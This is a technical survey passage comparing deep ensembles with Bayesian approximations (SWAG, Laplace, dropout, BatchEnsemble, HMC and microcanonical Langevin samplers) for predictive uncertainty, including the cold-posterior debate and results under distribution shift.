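Two earlier benchmarks had favoured deep ensembles over single-mode methods. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with dropout, variational inference, temperature scaling and methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under 80 combinations of corruption type and severity. Calibration was similar across methods under mild corruption, but ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated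 under severe corruption. Ensembles of up to 50 members did better still, but five members provided most of the gain.

Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images but much less well on corrupted ones. In a test on predicting ad clicks, it gave a worse Brier score on shifted data than no correction. A temperature that suits ordinary data can be wrong once accuracy drops.

The ranking had exceptions. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images but the best Brier scores under strong shifts. In the advertising test, dropout beat ensembles on the Brier score when Ovadia and colleagues replaced more than 60% of the categorical inputs with random values. Variational inference was hard to apply to larger networks. For CIFAR-10, the researchers removed a normalisation step, changed the nonlinear function and made only some of the layers variational,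 so the results are not entirely comparable with those of an ordinary ResNet. To make predictions on these images, dropout and variational inference averaged over 128 samples, while the ensemble averaged over ten networks.

Ashukha and colleagues put such results on a common scale with the deep ensemble equivalent. For a method m that averages k networks, it is the smallest deep ensemble with at least as good a score:

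DEE(m, k) = min{ l ≥ 1 : NLL of a deep ensemble of l networks ≤ NLL of m with k networks }

The size l can be a fraction, calculated by drawing straight lines between the scores of ensembles with whole numbers of networks. For example, if ensembles of two and three networks have NLLs of 0.170 and 0.155, a method that scores 0.160 with 50 samples matches an ensemble of about 2.7 networks.

They applied temperature scaling to every method before computing the NLL, so that no method gets credit for a correction that a single network could also use. After this scaling, ordinary single networks mostly caught up with variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation on three larger designs.

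The study covered four designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Apart from deep ensembles, the methods fell into three groups:

- Snapshot ensembles and cyclical stochastic-gradient sampling, which both cycle the learning rate within one long run, did best. On CIFAR, their value kept growing almost in proportion to the number of networks.
- SWAG and fast geometric ensembling, which collects networks from nearby points in one run, came next. Their value levelled off as the number of samples grew.
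- Dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation did worst.

Many popular methods needed dozens of samples to match a few separately trained networks. In one case, about 70 snapshots matched 100 separate networks, but Ashukha and colleagues suspect those separate networks had not trained long enough.

They also found that test-time augmentation, which averages one network's predictions over several randomly cropped or mirrored copies of an image, came close to a deep ensemble on ImageNet with only one network to train. The ensemble made the same number of predictions, all from one fixed crop. Giving each ensemble member a different crop improved the ensemble too, but only after temperature scaling, because the random crops disturbed its calibration.

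### Real shifts and fine-tuned networks

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used six of the real-world datasets in *WILDS* instead of artificial corruptions. One task is to identify species in photographs from new camera traps, and another is to classify land use in satellite images from later years. The researchers tested single-mode methods both alone and in ensembles, so MultiSWAG was one of several combinations.

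For convolutional networks, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single-mode methods. Most of these networks started from the same pretrained weights, with only the last layer initialised differently, yet they still differed enough for the ensemble to help. Replacing the ordinary members with SWAG or dropout networks brought only a small further gain.

Ensembles did not help on two text tasks with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Mean-field variational inference on the last layer gave the highest accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned copies all ended in one mode because they started close together, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the image networks also started close together and still gained from averaging. The number of training steps doesn't explain the difference either, since one text task used about 84,000 and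 one image task about 97,000. Both text tasks used the same architecture, so the result may not hold for other transformers.

They also compared the methods' predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from HMC. Single SWAG, dropout and some variational networks came closer to HMC than deep ensembles did, the reverse of Wilson and Izmailov's regression result. Other researchers doubt that these HMC samples represent the posterior well. The methods ranked differently on closeness to the Bayesian average than on accuracy under shift.

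In *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, Holodnak and Wollaber (2021) had also found little benefit from sampling around each mode. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and averaged one to 16 modes. Adding a mode lowered the Brier score for every design and method. Sampling the last layer, by variational inference or a Markov chain method, mostly made little difference.

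Holodnak and Wollaber tested whether the benefit of exploring a mode comes from finding a better point or from averaging several nearby networks. They continued each run for a few passes at a small constant learning rate, then used either the final network alone or the networks from the last ten passes. Both versions were at least as good as ordinary training, and clearly better for deep ensembles of two designs. Their results were almost identical, so the extra passes had found a better point and averaging added almost nothing. Holodnak and Wollaber attribute this to their simple sampling methods and do not conclude that exploring a mode is useless. A larger learning rate might have produced more variety.

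### Large ensembles gain little from local detail

Jordahn and colleagues tested the combination more thoroughly. They trained 30 networks for each of five pairs of dataset and architecture. Around each network, they fitted SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and a more flexible version of the Laplace approximation with a learned transformation that bends the Gaussian into other shapes. For each method, they formed 30 random ensembles of two, five, ten and 20 members. For methods with a local distribution, they averaged 200 sampled networks in total.

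The table gives the test NLL for one run and for 20. "Plain" means the originally trained networks. The molecule task predicts a continuous energy, so its NLL can be negative.

| Task | Plain, 1 | SWA, 1 | SWAG, 1 | Plain, 20 | SWA, 20 | SWAG, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.127 |
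| CIFAR-100 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.412 | 0.486 | 0.401 | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
| Energy of molecules | −3.091 | −3.160 | −3.152 | −3.356 | −3.424 | −3.382 |

With one run, SWAG beat the plain network on every task. On the deep-ensemble scale, though without temperature scaling, one SWAG run matched an ensemble of about 1.9 plain networks for the smaller CIFAR-10 design, between two and five for the larger one, and about 1.5 for CIFAR-100. With 20 runs, the plain ensemble beat MultiSWAG on four of the five tasks. Across all tasks and methods, plain networks had the worst average rank for NLL with one run and the best with 10 or 20.

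The pattern did not hold on every task. On the molecule task, MultiSWAG and ensembles with the flexible Laplace approximation stayed ahead. Ensembles of dropout networks also beat plain ensembles of 20 on the molecule and sentiment tasks, which Jordahn and colleagues attribute to better regularisation during training. Many of the differences were small. For example, MultiSWAG trailed by 0.004 for the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

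The experiments ruled out some simple explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples would not have helped, since the scores had already levelled off. Weighting the members unequally would not have helped on the image tasks checked, because the weights that worked best on validation data were almost exactly equal.

They then multiplied every covariance matrix by a number λ between 0.001 and 1. At 0.001, MultiSWAG is almost the same as MultiSWA, and a Laplace ensemble almost the same as a plain one. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, shrinking the covariances improved the NLL in all but one case. For MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10, intermediate values of λ worked better than the plain ensemble or the full covariance, mainly with five or ten members. Some local variation can therefore help, but the amount that suits a single network is usually too much for an ensemble.

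Jordahn and colleagues suggest that this happens because they tuned each member separately. Averaging networks that disagree lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy. This corrects the overconfidence of plain networks, but it can make an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident. The calibration errors on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. For plain networks, the error fell from 0.066 with one member to 0.019 with two, then rose to 0.049 with 20. For SWAG, it rose from 0.020 with one run to 0.079 with 20. Seligmann and colleagues also found that ensembles tended to become underconfident when the single networks were already fairly well calibrated.

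This suggests that part of MultiSWAG's disadvantage is easy to correct. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 20 was 79.4% accurate with SWAG and 79.2% without it, so the worse NLL came from the probabilities it assigned, not the labels it predicted. Temperature scaling, which Ashukha and colleagues consider necessary for a fair comparison, might remove much of the NLL gap. It could not explain the result for the larger CIFAR-10 network, where MultiSWAG was also slightly less accurate, at 95.8% against 96.1%.

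Jordahn and colleagues mention other possible causes. SWAG and the ordinary Laplace approximation assume a Gaussian shape, and both Laplace versions treat only the last layer as uncertain. The prior on the weights may also be poor. The experiments are therefore evidence against these approximations, not against averaging over the true posterior within each mode.

Ensembles with local distributions kept a small advantage on unfamiliar inputs, even with ten or 20 members. The test measured how often a model was less certain about an input from another dataset than about one from its own test set. However, these ensembles usually had a worse NLL on ordinary data, since lower confidence hurts when a model makes few mistakes. The best method varied by dataset, and MultiSWA beat MultiSWAG on the molecule task. These results are compatible with Wilson and Izmailov's, whose gains were clearest with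 few training runs and on severely corrupted images, where models make many mistakes and lower confidence helps.

### Equal training cost and equal prediction cost

The answer also depends on which resource is limited. In Wilson and Izmailov's experiments, SWAG collected its weights during the normal training period, so MultiSWAG took the same amount of compute to train as a deep ensemble with the same number of runs. With that equal training compute, MultiSWAG did better on corrupted images.

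Jordahn and colleagues added SWAG after normal training. For their smaller image networks, this meant up to 100 further passes on top of the original 100, so five SWAG runs took about as much training as ten plain ones. The ten plain networks, which covered more modes, did better, with an NLL of 0.143 against 0.149 for the five SWAG runs on CIFAR-10, and 0.770 against 0.802 on CIFAR-100.

The larger CIFAR-10 network gave the opposite result. It needed up to 200 passes for normal training and only 25 more for SWAG. One SWAG run had an NLL of 0.146, compared with 0.161 for two plain networks trained for up to 400 passes in total. But these counts leave out tuning. Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 learning rates for each SWAG run, which brings the total for one large network to as much as 725 passes, more than three plain networks need. Reusing one learning rate for all runs would take far fewer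 passes.

The case for several modes is much stronger when methods use the same amount of compute for prediction. Averaging two plain networks of the smaller CIFAR-10 design gave an NLL of 0.175, slightly better than the 0.180 that SWAG reached by averaging 200 samples from one run. SWAG also needs more memory because it stores many sets of weights for each run, 100 for most of these networks. In the benchmark by Ashukha and colleagues, every method averaged the same number of predictions, and deep ensembles performed clearly better than the others.

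Two local methods avoid most of the extra computation at prediction time. A last-layer Laplace approximation runs the rest of the network once and repeats only the final step, which is why Jordahn and colleagues suggest it when memory allows only a few networks. SWA produces a single network per run, so predicting with it takes no more computation than predicting with an ordinarily trained network. With 20 members, however, SWA clearly beat the plain ensemble on only two of the five tasks and clearly did worse on two others.

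### Can the members share most of their weights?

BatchEnsemble tries to avoid the cost of several full networks. All its members share a weight matrix W in each layer, and member i multiplies the matrix entry by entry with a pattern made from two short vectors:

Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ

The vector sᵢ rescales the layer's inputs and rᵢ rescales its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need about 1,049,000 weights, while BatchEnsemble needs about 266,000, which is 1.6% more than one network.

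*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble, dropout and a deep ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble also had four members, and dropout averaged four predictions. The last column gives the NLL on severely corrupted images.

| Method | Weights (millions) | Training time | Accuracy | NLL | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
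| Single network | 11.17 | 15 min | 94.1% | 0.237 | 2.545 |
| Dropout | 11.17 | 18 min | 93.6% | 0.210 | 2.054 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 min | 93.8% | 0.230 | 2.357 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 75 min | 95.2% | 0.152 | 1.682 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network. It saved memory but little training time, because every member processed every training example. Its members made almost the same predictions. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence on ordinary test images was 0.002, compared with 0.022 for dropout and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the members almost never disagreed, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction.

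Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small share of the weight settings available to separate networks. That alone does not explain the result, because even a small set of weight settings can contain very different functions. They then tried a more flexible version that changes the individual filters of a convolutional layer. This change increased the divergence to 0.010 but lowered accuracy to 93.1%.

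The method's original paper reported better results with wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 passes instead of 75. It did not measure how much the members disagreed, so the improvement may have come from the larger networks and longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues have not yet repeated their test at that scale.

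## Does near-exact Bayesian averaging beat a few trained solutions?

Deep ensembles usually beat low-compute approximations of the posterior, but comparing them with the Bayesian model average (BMA) itself requires samples from the full posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most trusted way to get these samples. Neal ran it on a network with 16 hidden units in 1993, and Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it on a modern image classifier in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021).

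### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

The particle that HMC simulates has the weights w as its position and the summed regularised loss, E(w), as its height. It also has a momentum m, with one number for each weight. Each round has four steps:

1. Push the particle in a random direction by drawing every number in m from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Let the particle slide, in many small steps of size Δ. Each step adds −(Δ/2)∇E(w) to the momentum, adds Δm to the weights, and then adds −(Δ/2)∇E(w) to the momentum again, using the new weights.
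3. Compare the total energy, E(w) + ½|m|², before and after the slide. Accept the new weights with probability min{1, exp(energy before − energy after)}, and otherwise go back to the old ones.
4. Record the current weights and start again with a new push.

Suppose there is one weight with E(w) = w²/2, and the particle starts at w = 1 with no momentum. With Δ = 0.5, one small step changes the momentum to −0.25, then the weight to 0.875, then the momentum again to −0.47. The total energy falls from 0.500 to 0.493. A frictionless particle would keep the same energy, so the difference is an error caused by the finite step. The accept-or-reject rule corrects for such errors. If the energy rises by 0.1 over a whole slide, HMC accepts the move with probability e^(−0.1), or 90%.

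A long slide gives a new sample that depends little on the previous one. Izmailov and colleagues used a slide length of πα/2, where α is the prior's standard deviation. If the posterior were a Gaussian of the same width as the prior, this length would make the new position depend only on the random push. Their prior variance was 1/5, so the length was 0.70, and each sample took 70,248 steps of size 0.00001. Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes about as much computation as one epoch (a full pass through the data) of ordinary training.

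Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains of 290 rounds each and discarded the first 50 rounds of each, which left 720 samples. The 870 rounds took about 61 million epochs. (A table in the paper gives 50 million, which seems to leave out the discarded rounds.) The deep ensemble had 50 networks, each trained for 500 epochs, so HMC took roughly 2,400 times as much computation. HMC ran on 512 of Google's TPU chips and needed about an hour per sample. They used it to study the posterior and call it impractical for most real uses.

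### HMC wins on ordinary test data

The network was a ResNet-20 modified to suit Bayesian sampling, with a smooth nonlinear function in place of ReLU and a normalisation step that treated each image separately. All methods learned from the same 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, without the usual data augmentation (adding randomly flipped and shifted copies). The table gives each method's accuracy on ordinary images, its average accuracy over 16 kinds of corruption at five levels, and how often it chose the same label as HMC on ordinary images.

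| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | Same label as HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

Langevin sampling adds random noise to SGD steps and omits the accept-or-reject rule. For HMC, the last column compares one chain with the other two combined. Deep ensembles came closer to HMC than variational inference did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument for treating ensembles as approximately Bayesian.

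Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, scored the published samples from all three chains together. The table compares these samples with two kinds of 50-network ensemble that the researchers trained.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, three chains | 90.7% | 0.307 | 67.4% | 1.205 |
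| Plain ensemble | 88.8% | 0.339 | 62.8% | 1.477 |
| Dropout ensemble | 90.8% | 0.301 | 68.5% | 1.167 |

HMC beat plain ensembles on both accuracy and NLL, by a wide margin on CIFAR-100. It also beat them on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model must label positive or negative. One caption in the paper by Izmailov and colleagues gives the size of the IMDB ensemble as 10 networks, but the main text and the table of settings give 50, which is probably right.

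The individual HMC networks were often overconfident. On some test images, the probability of the true class varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between samples, and only the average was sensible. But the average was too cautious, with a calibration error of 0.059 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.028 for the plain ensemble. Its lower NLL therefore did not come from better calibration.

The dropout ensemble greatly weakens the case for near-exact sampling. Balabanov and colleagues trained 50 networks with dropout in the ordinary way and took one prediction from each, with dropout left on. These 50 predictions together matched or slightly beat HMC's 720. They chose the dropout rates to reproduce HMC's results, so they needed HMC as a guide. Still, most of what HMC gained over a plain ensemble was evidently available with a tiny fraction of the computation.

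### Why HMC fails on corrupted images

On corrupted images, HMC was no better on average than a single network and about six points worse than the deep ensemble. HMC did worse than the single network when the corruption was severe. With the strongest pixelation, it classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for a single network.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the problem to inputs that never vary in the training data. In MNIST, for example, the pixels in the corners are black in every image. A small network shows what happens. Suppose its output is

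max(0, ux + vz)

where x is a pixel in the middle of the image and z is a corner pixel that is always 0 in training. Suppose also that the training data fix u at 1. They can't tell us anything about v, because v is always multiplied by zero. The likelihood is the same for every v, so the posterior for v is simply the prior, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. MAP training treats v very differently. The only term in the regularised loss that contains v is the penalty v²/2, so training shrinks v to 0.

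Suppose noise has raised the corner pixel to z = 2 in a new image with x = 1. The MAP network still outputs 1 because it ignores the corner. In the BMA, the sum inside the unit is 1 + 2v, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. About 31% of the sampled networks output 0, others output far too much, and the average output is 1.40. The errors do not cancel because the unit sets negative sums to 0 but leaves large positive ones unchanged. Real images have many such pixels. If 100 corner pixels each rise to 0.5, the standard deviation grows to 5 and the average output to 2.5, while the MAP network still outputs 1.

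Black corners are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. Any fixed linear relation among the inputs has the same effect. In convolutional networks, so does a linear relation that holds within every small patch. Noise breaks these relations, and it was among the most damaging corruptions for HMC. On MNIST, adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the BMA but barely affected the MAP solution. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation instead, the two were about equally robust.

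Deep ensembles avoid this problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution. Weight decay is mainly what protects them, since without it the unused weights would stay at their random starting values. SWAG and dropout also stay close to MAP solutions, and both do well on corrupted images. When an approximate Bayesian method does well on such images, it may therefore be approximating the posterior badly, as Izmailov and colleagues point out. This caveat applies to MultiSWAG, whose clearest gains were on corrupted images.

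The failure does not contradict the proof that the BMA is optimal, because the proof assumes that the prior is right. Under an ordinary Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as any other, and someone who believed that should indeed be unsure when the corner lights up. Nobody who builds image classifiers believes it. The follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposes a better prior for the first layer, a Gaussian with covariance

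αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. A pixel that never varies gets a prior variance of only ε. If ε = 0.0001 in the example, 2v has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the average output is 1.00.

With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles in many of the tests, which used small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But HMC still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the new prior did little by itself for a convolutional network on MNIST.

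### The dispute over cold posteriors

A year before the HMC experiments, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that Bayesian averaging predicts worse than a single trained network unless someone deliberately distorts the posterior. The distortion uses a temperature T:

p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1, which is like counting every training example 1/T times and raising the prior to the power 1/T. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the MAP solution. In the toy cat photograph example, setting T = ½ changes the posterior probabilities from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.1, and raises the averaged probability of "cat" from 0.80 to 0.86.

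Wenzel and colleagues used Langevin sampling with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and with a text model on IMDB. At temperature T = 1, the average did worse than one network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL improved greatly below T = 0.1, and the average then beat the single network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier papers on Bayesian deep learning had also used cold posteriors (T < 1), two of them by accident.

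The researchers checked whether bad sampling caused the result. On small networks with artificial data, their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and T = 1 was best, as it should be when the model is right. More samples would not have helped much either, since extrapolating to an infinite number at T = 1 gives an NLL of 0.341 on CIFAR-10, still worse than a cold posterior. They suspected the prior, because a network drawn at random from it tends to favour the same few classes for every image. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior's advantage.

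Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation. They ran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using either batch normalisation, which mixes information between images, or a form of normalisation that treats each image separately. The table gives accuracy, with the NLL in brackets.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% (0.376) | 91.1% (0.282) |
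| Separate | Yes | 85.5% (0.434) | 89.6% (0.317) |
| Batch | No | 86.9% (0.401) | 85.2% (0.479) |
| Separate | No | 84.3% (0.471) | 80.8% (0.574) |

Cooling helped with data augmentation and hurt without it. A plausible reason is that the network trains on many versions of each photograph, but the likelihood counts them as one example. Cooling in effect counts that example several times, which is closer to correct. On IMDB, which has no augmentation, HMC had its best accuracy and NLL at T = 1 out of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Izmailov and colleagues could not reproduce the poor IMDB result that Wenzel and colleagues had reported at T = 1, even with the original code. Using its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy, compared with the reported 81%.

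This answers the claim that Bayesian averaging needs cooling in general, but it shows how artificial the HMC comparison was. The best result in the table used both augmentation and a cold posterior. The single ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 92.2%, while the three HMC chains reached 90.7% without it. The two networks differed in normalisation and in the number of training images, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, HMC beat ordinary training only when neither used augmentation, a standard technique that is easy to use in ordinary training but not in HMC.

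The experiments in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) produced the effect with augmentation alone, but also with only an unsuitable prior or only curation, which means keeping only examples whose labels are clear. If three people label a photograph independently and it enters the dataset only if they agree, the probability that all three choose "cat" is p³, where p is the probability that one person does. The log-likelihood should then count that photograph three times, which is like lowering the temperature of the likelihood to ⅓. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. Arbel and colleagues add that priors with heavier tails and a likelihood that better describes label noise both reduce the effect, but in 2023 they considered it not fully explained.

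*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong model or prior produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it does not fit the training data closely enough. Augmentation, curation and a bad prior could all cause such underfitting. It also shows that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model, with another likelihood and prior, so tuning T amounts to choosing a better model. Wilson and Izmailov made a similar argument in 2020, which Wenzel and colleagues rejected.

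*Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect beyond labelled images, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Across 50 random seeds on a set of simple video games, lower temperatures were clearly associated with better play. The same paper cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature stops affecting predictions once there is enough data. That fits the underfitting account, because a program learning by play starts with almost no data.

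Cooling also shrinks the random weights on unused inputs, which might help with corrupted images. In the one-pixel example, T = 0.01 reduces the standard deviation of v from 1 to 0.1, which brings the average output back to 1.00. The follow-up on covariate shift tested this temperature on small networks and found little improvement on average. Cooling helped against some kinds of noise, but on MNIST it made results worse for changed brightness and added stripes.

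### Did the chains cover the posterior?

All these conclusions about the BMA depend on whether the HMC samples represent the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a standard measure called R̂, which compares the chains with one another. For three long chains it is approximately

R̂ ≈ 1 + (4/3)(V/W)

where V is the variance of the three chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If the chains all sample the same distribution, their averages are close together and R̂ is near 1. For example, suppose the chains give an image average "cat" probabilities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the samples within each chain have a standard deviation of 0.3. Then V = 0.0025, W = 0.09 and R̂ is about 1.04, which passes the usual limit of 1.1. For a weight that averages −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the three chains, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each, R̂ is about 34.

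R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also low for most individual weights, but very high for enough of them to show that the chains were sampling different regions of the weights. Some of this difference is harmless, because two chains that have settled into relabelled copies of the same networks would have a high R̂ for their weights but make the same predictions. We can't tell from R̂ whether this has happened or a chain has missed an important region.

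One chain's predictions agreed with those of the other two on only 94% of ordinary test images and 86% of corrupted ones. Combining the three chains raised accuracy from 89.6% to 90.7%, which would be surprising if each chain had already drawn many independent samples from across the whole posterior.

A more serious objection is that all three chains could misestimate the probability of each region in the same way, and their agreement on predictions would not reveal it. A correct sampler must spend time in each region according to its volume as well as its loss, and singular learning theory implies that volume can matter a great deal. If the chains spent too much time in small regions, they would overweight the solutions that should generalise worse according to the theory.

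This objection is right about what R̂ can prove, and Izmailov and colleagues accept that a sampler may never find the region that holds most of the probability. The most likely failure is that the chains move between regions too rarely. If a chain moved between them often, the accept-or-reject rule would ensure that it visited each in the right proportion. There is some evidence that a single chain does move between regions. On a flat slice through three samples from one chain, the samples lie in what look like three separate peaks, which the chain probably reached along low-loss paths outside the slice.

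The objection is weaker as an explanation of HMC's poor results. It assumes that a correct Bayesian average should not generalise worse than SGD, but HMC beat a single network by more than six points on ordinary test data. HMC did worse only under distribution shift, where the one-pixel example shows that even a perfect sampler would fail with the same prior. The results on corrupted images are therefore little evidence of faulty sampling. The ordinary test scores do not prove that the sampling was accurate either, because a biased sample of good and varied networks can also predict well.

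### Starting the sampler from trained networks

Recent work has mostly stopped trying to cover the posterior from scratch. It trains a deep ensemble first and then samples around each member. An early version from 2024 used NUTS, a form of HMC that chooses the length of each slide automatically, and spent most of its time on sampling. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced NUTS with a faster sampler in which the particle always moves at the same speed:

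dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ)[∇ log p(w|D)/(d − 1) dt + η dB]

Here u is the unit vector in the direction of motion, and d is the number of weights. The gradient turns the particle towards higher posterior density, and the noise dB, of strength η, randomly changes its direction. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any change along the direction of motion, so the speed stays constant.

Each chain takes 50,000 steps to tune itself and move away from the trained solution, which is a peak and so not typical of the posterior around it. It then takes 10,000 more steps, from which the method keeps 100 or 1,000 samples. Sommer and colleagues leave out the accept-or-reject rule because it would force very small steps when there are many weights. They accept a slight bias as a result and control it by monitoring the error in the energy. A chain needs 120,000 gradient calculations, compared with up to about 1.1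 million for NUTS.

On six small regression datasets, the new method had a lower NLL than both the plain ensemble and the NUTS version. On the largest, a protein dataset, training the ensemble took 12 minutes and gave an NLL of 1.024. The new sampler added 20 minutes and lowered the NLL to 0.750, while NUTS added 153 minutes and lowered it to 0.760. The next table gives the NLL for some larger classifiers. "One chain" is the average score of the individual chains.

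| Task | Weights | Plain ensemble | One chain | All chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,452 | 0.179 | 0.209 | 0.129 |
| FashionMNIST, small network | 7,452 | 0.486 | 0.684 | 0.430 |
| FashionMNIST, larger network | 61,706 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| IMDB | 68,448 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.544 |
| IMDB, pretrained word vectors | 106,190 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.491 |

Sampling around each solution helped most on the smallest networks. For the larger FashionMNIST network, a single chain did as well as the whole plain ensemble, but for the small one it did much worse, so several starting points were still essential. These gains seem to conflict with Jordahn and colleagues' finding that large ensembles gain little from local detail. Better local sampling may explain the difference, but so may network size, since the networks here are tiny by current standards. The sampled ensembles also use more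 compute for prediction, because they average at least 100 networks for every one in the plain ensemble.

Starting the chains from trained networks does not ensure that each region gets the correct weight. Every chain contributes the same number of samples, regardless of how much posterior probability its region holds. If the chains stay near their starting points, each region's weight depends on how many training runs ended there, as in a deep ensemble.

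The sampler also needs the gradient over all the training data at every step, which rules out large datasets. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to small random batches, which make the gradient noisy. This noise could replace the random term η dB if it were equally strong in every direction, but real gradient noise is uneven, and they proved that the unevenness pulls the samples away from the posterior. They corrected for it by keeping a running estimate of the noise in each weight's gradient and rescaling the weights to even it out.

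Tests of the remedy used distributions with known answers and measured the squared error in the average of θ² for each coordinate θ, relative to the variance of θ². On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with noise of different strength in each coordinate, rescaling reduced this error from 0.245 to 0.038. With noise that was correlated between coordinates, the error fell from 0.502 to 0.055. The full-data sampler had an error of 0.0001, so the batch version is still far from exact, although it needs much less computation per step.

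## Would a larger single network do as well?

Someone with enough compute to train and run an ensemble of four networks could train one larger network instead, so the ensemble should be compared with that larger network as well as with its own members.

### One wide network against four ordinary ones

In 2022, Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with larger single networks that predict equally well. They averaged the predictions of four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the result with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of similar design. The ensemble and the single network both had Brier scores of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set built by the same procedure, on which networks usually do worse.

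An ensemble and a wide network with equal average scores could still improve predictions for different images. Abe and colleagues therefore calculated how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 for every image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Part of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18 score. But the improvements were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks, matched with the same wide network, gave a similar result.

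So averaging helps mostly on the images where a larger network also helps. This counts against the idea that disagreement between members supplies something a single network can't learn.

### Uncertainty and effective robustness

Many researchers value ensembles mainly for their behaviour on shifted data, where members disagree more and the average becomes less confident. To test whether disagreement is responsible, Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. For this measure,

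uncertainty of the average = variance of the members + mean uncertainty of the members

Networks P and Q assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the true class. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.30. The variance of their predictions is 0.18, and their average prediction of 0.6 has an uncertainty of 0.48.

The variance was higher on shifted images, but when Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members had the same mean uncertainty, it was almost the same. Members disagree more on shifted images because each member is unsure about more of them, and a single network's own uncertainty already shows this. However, the shifted images all belonged to the training classes, so the result is weak evidence about completely unfamiliar inputs, such as the house numbers that Fort and colleagues used.

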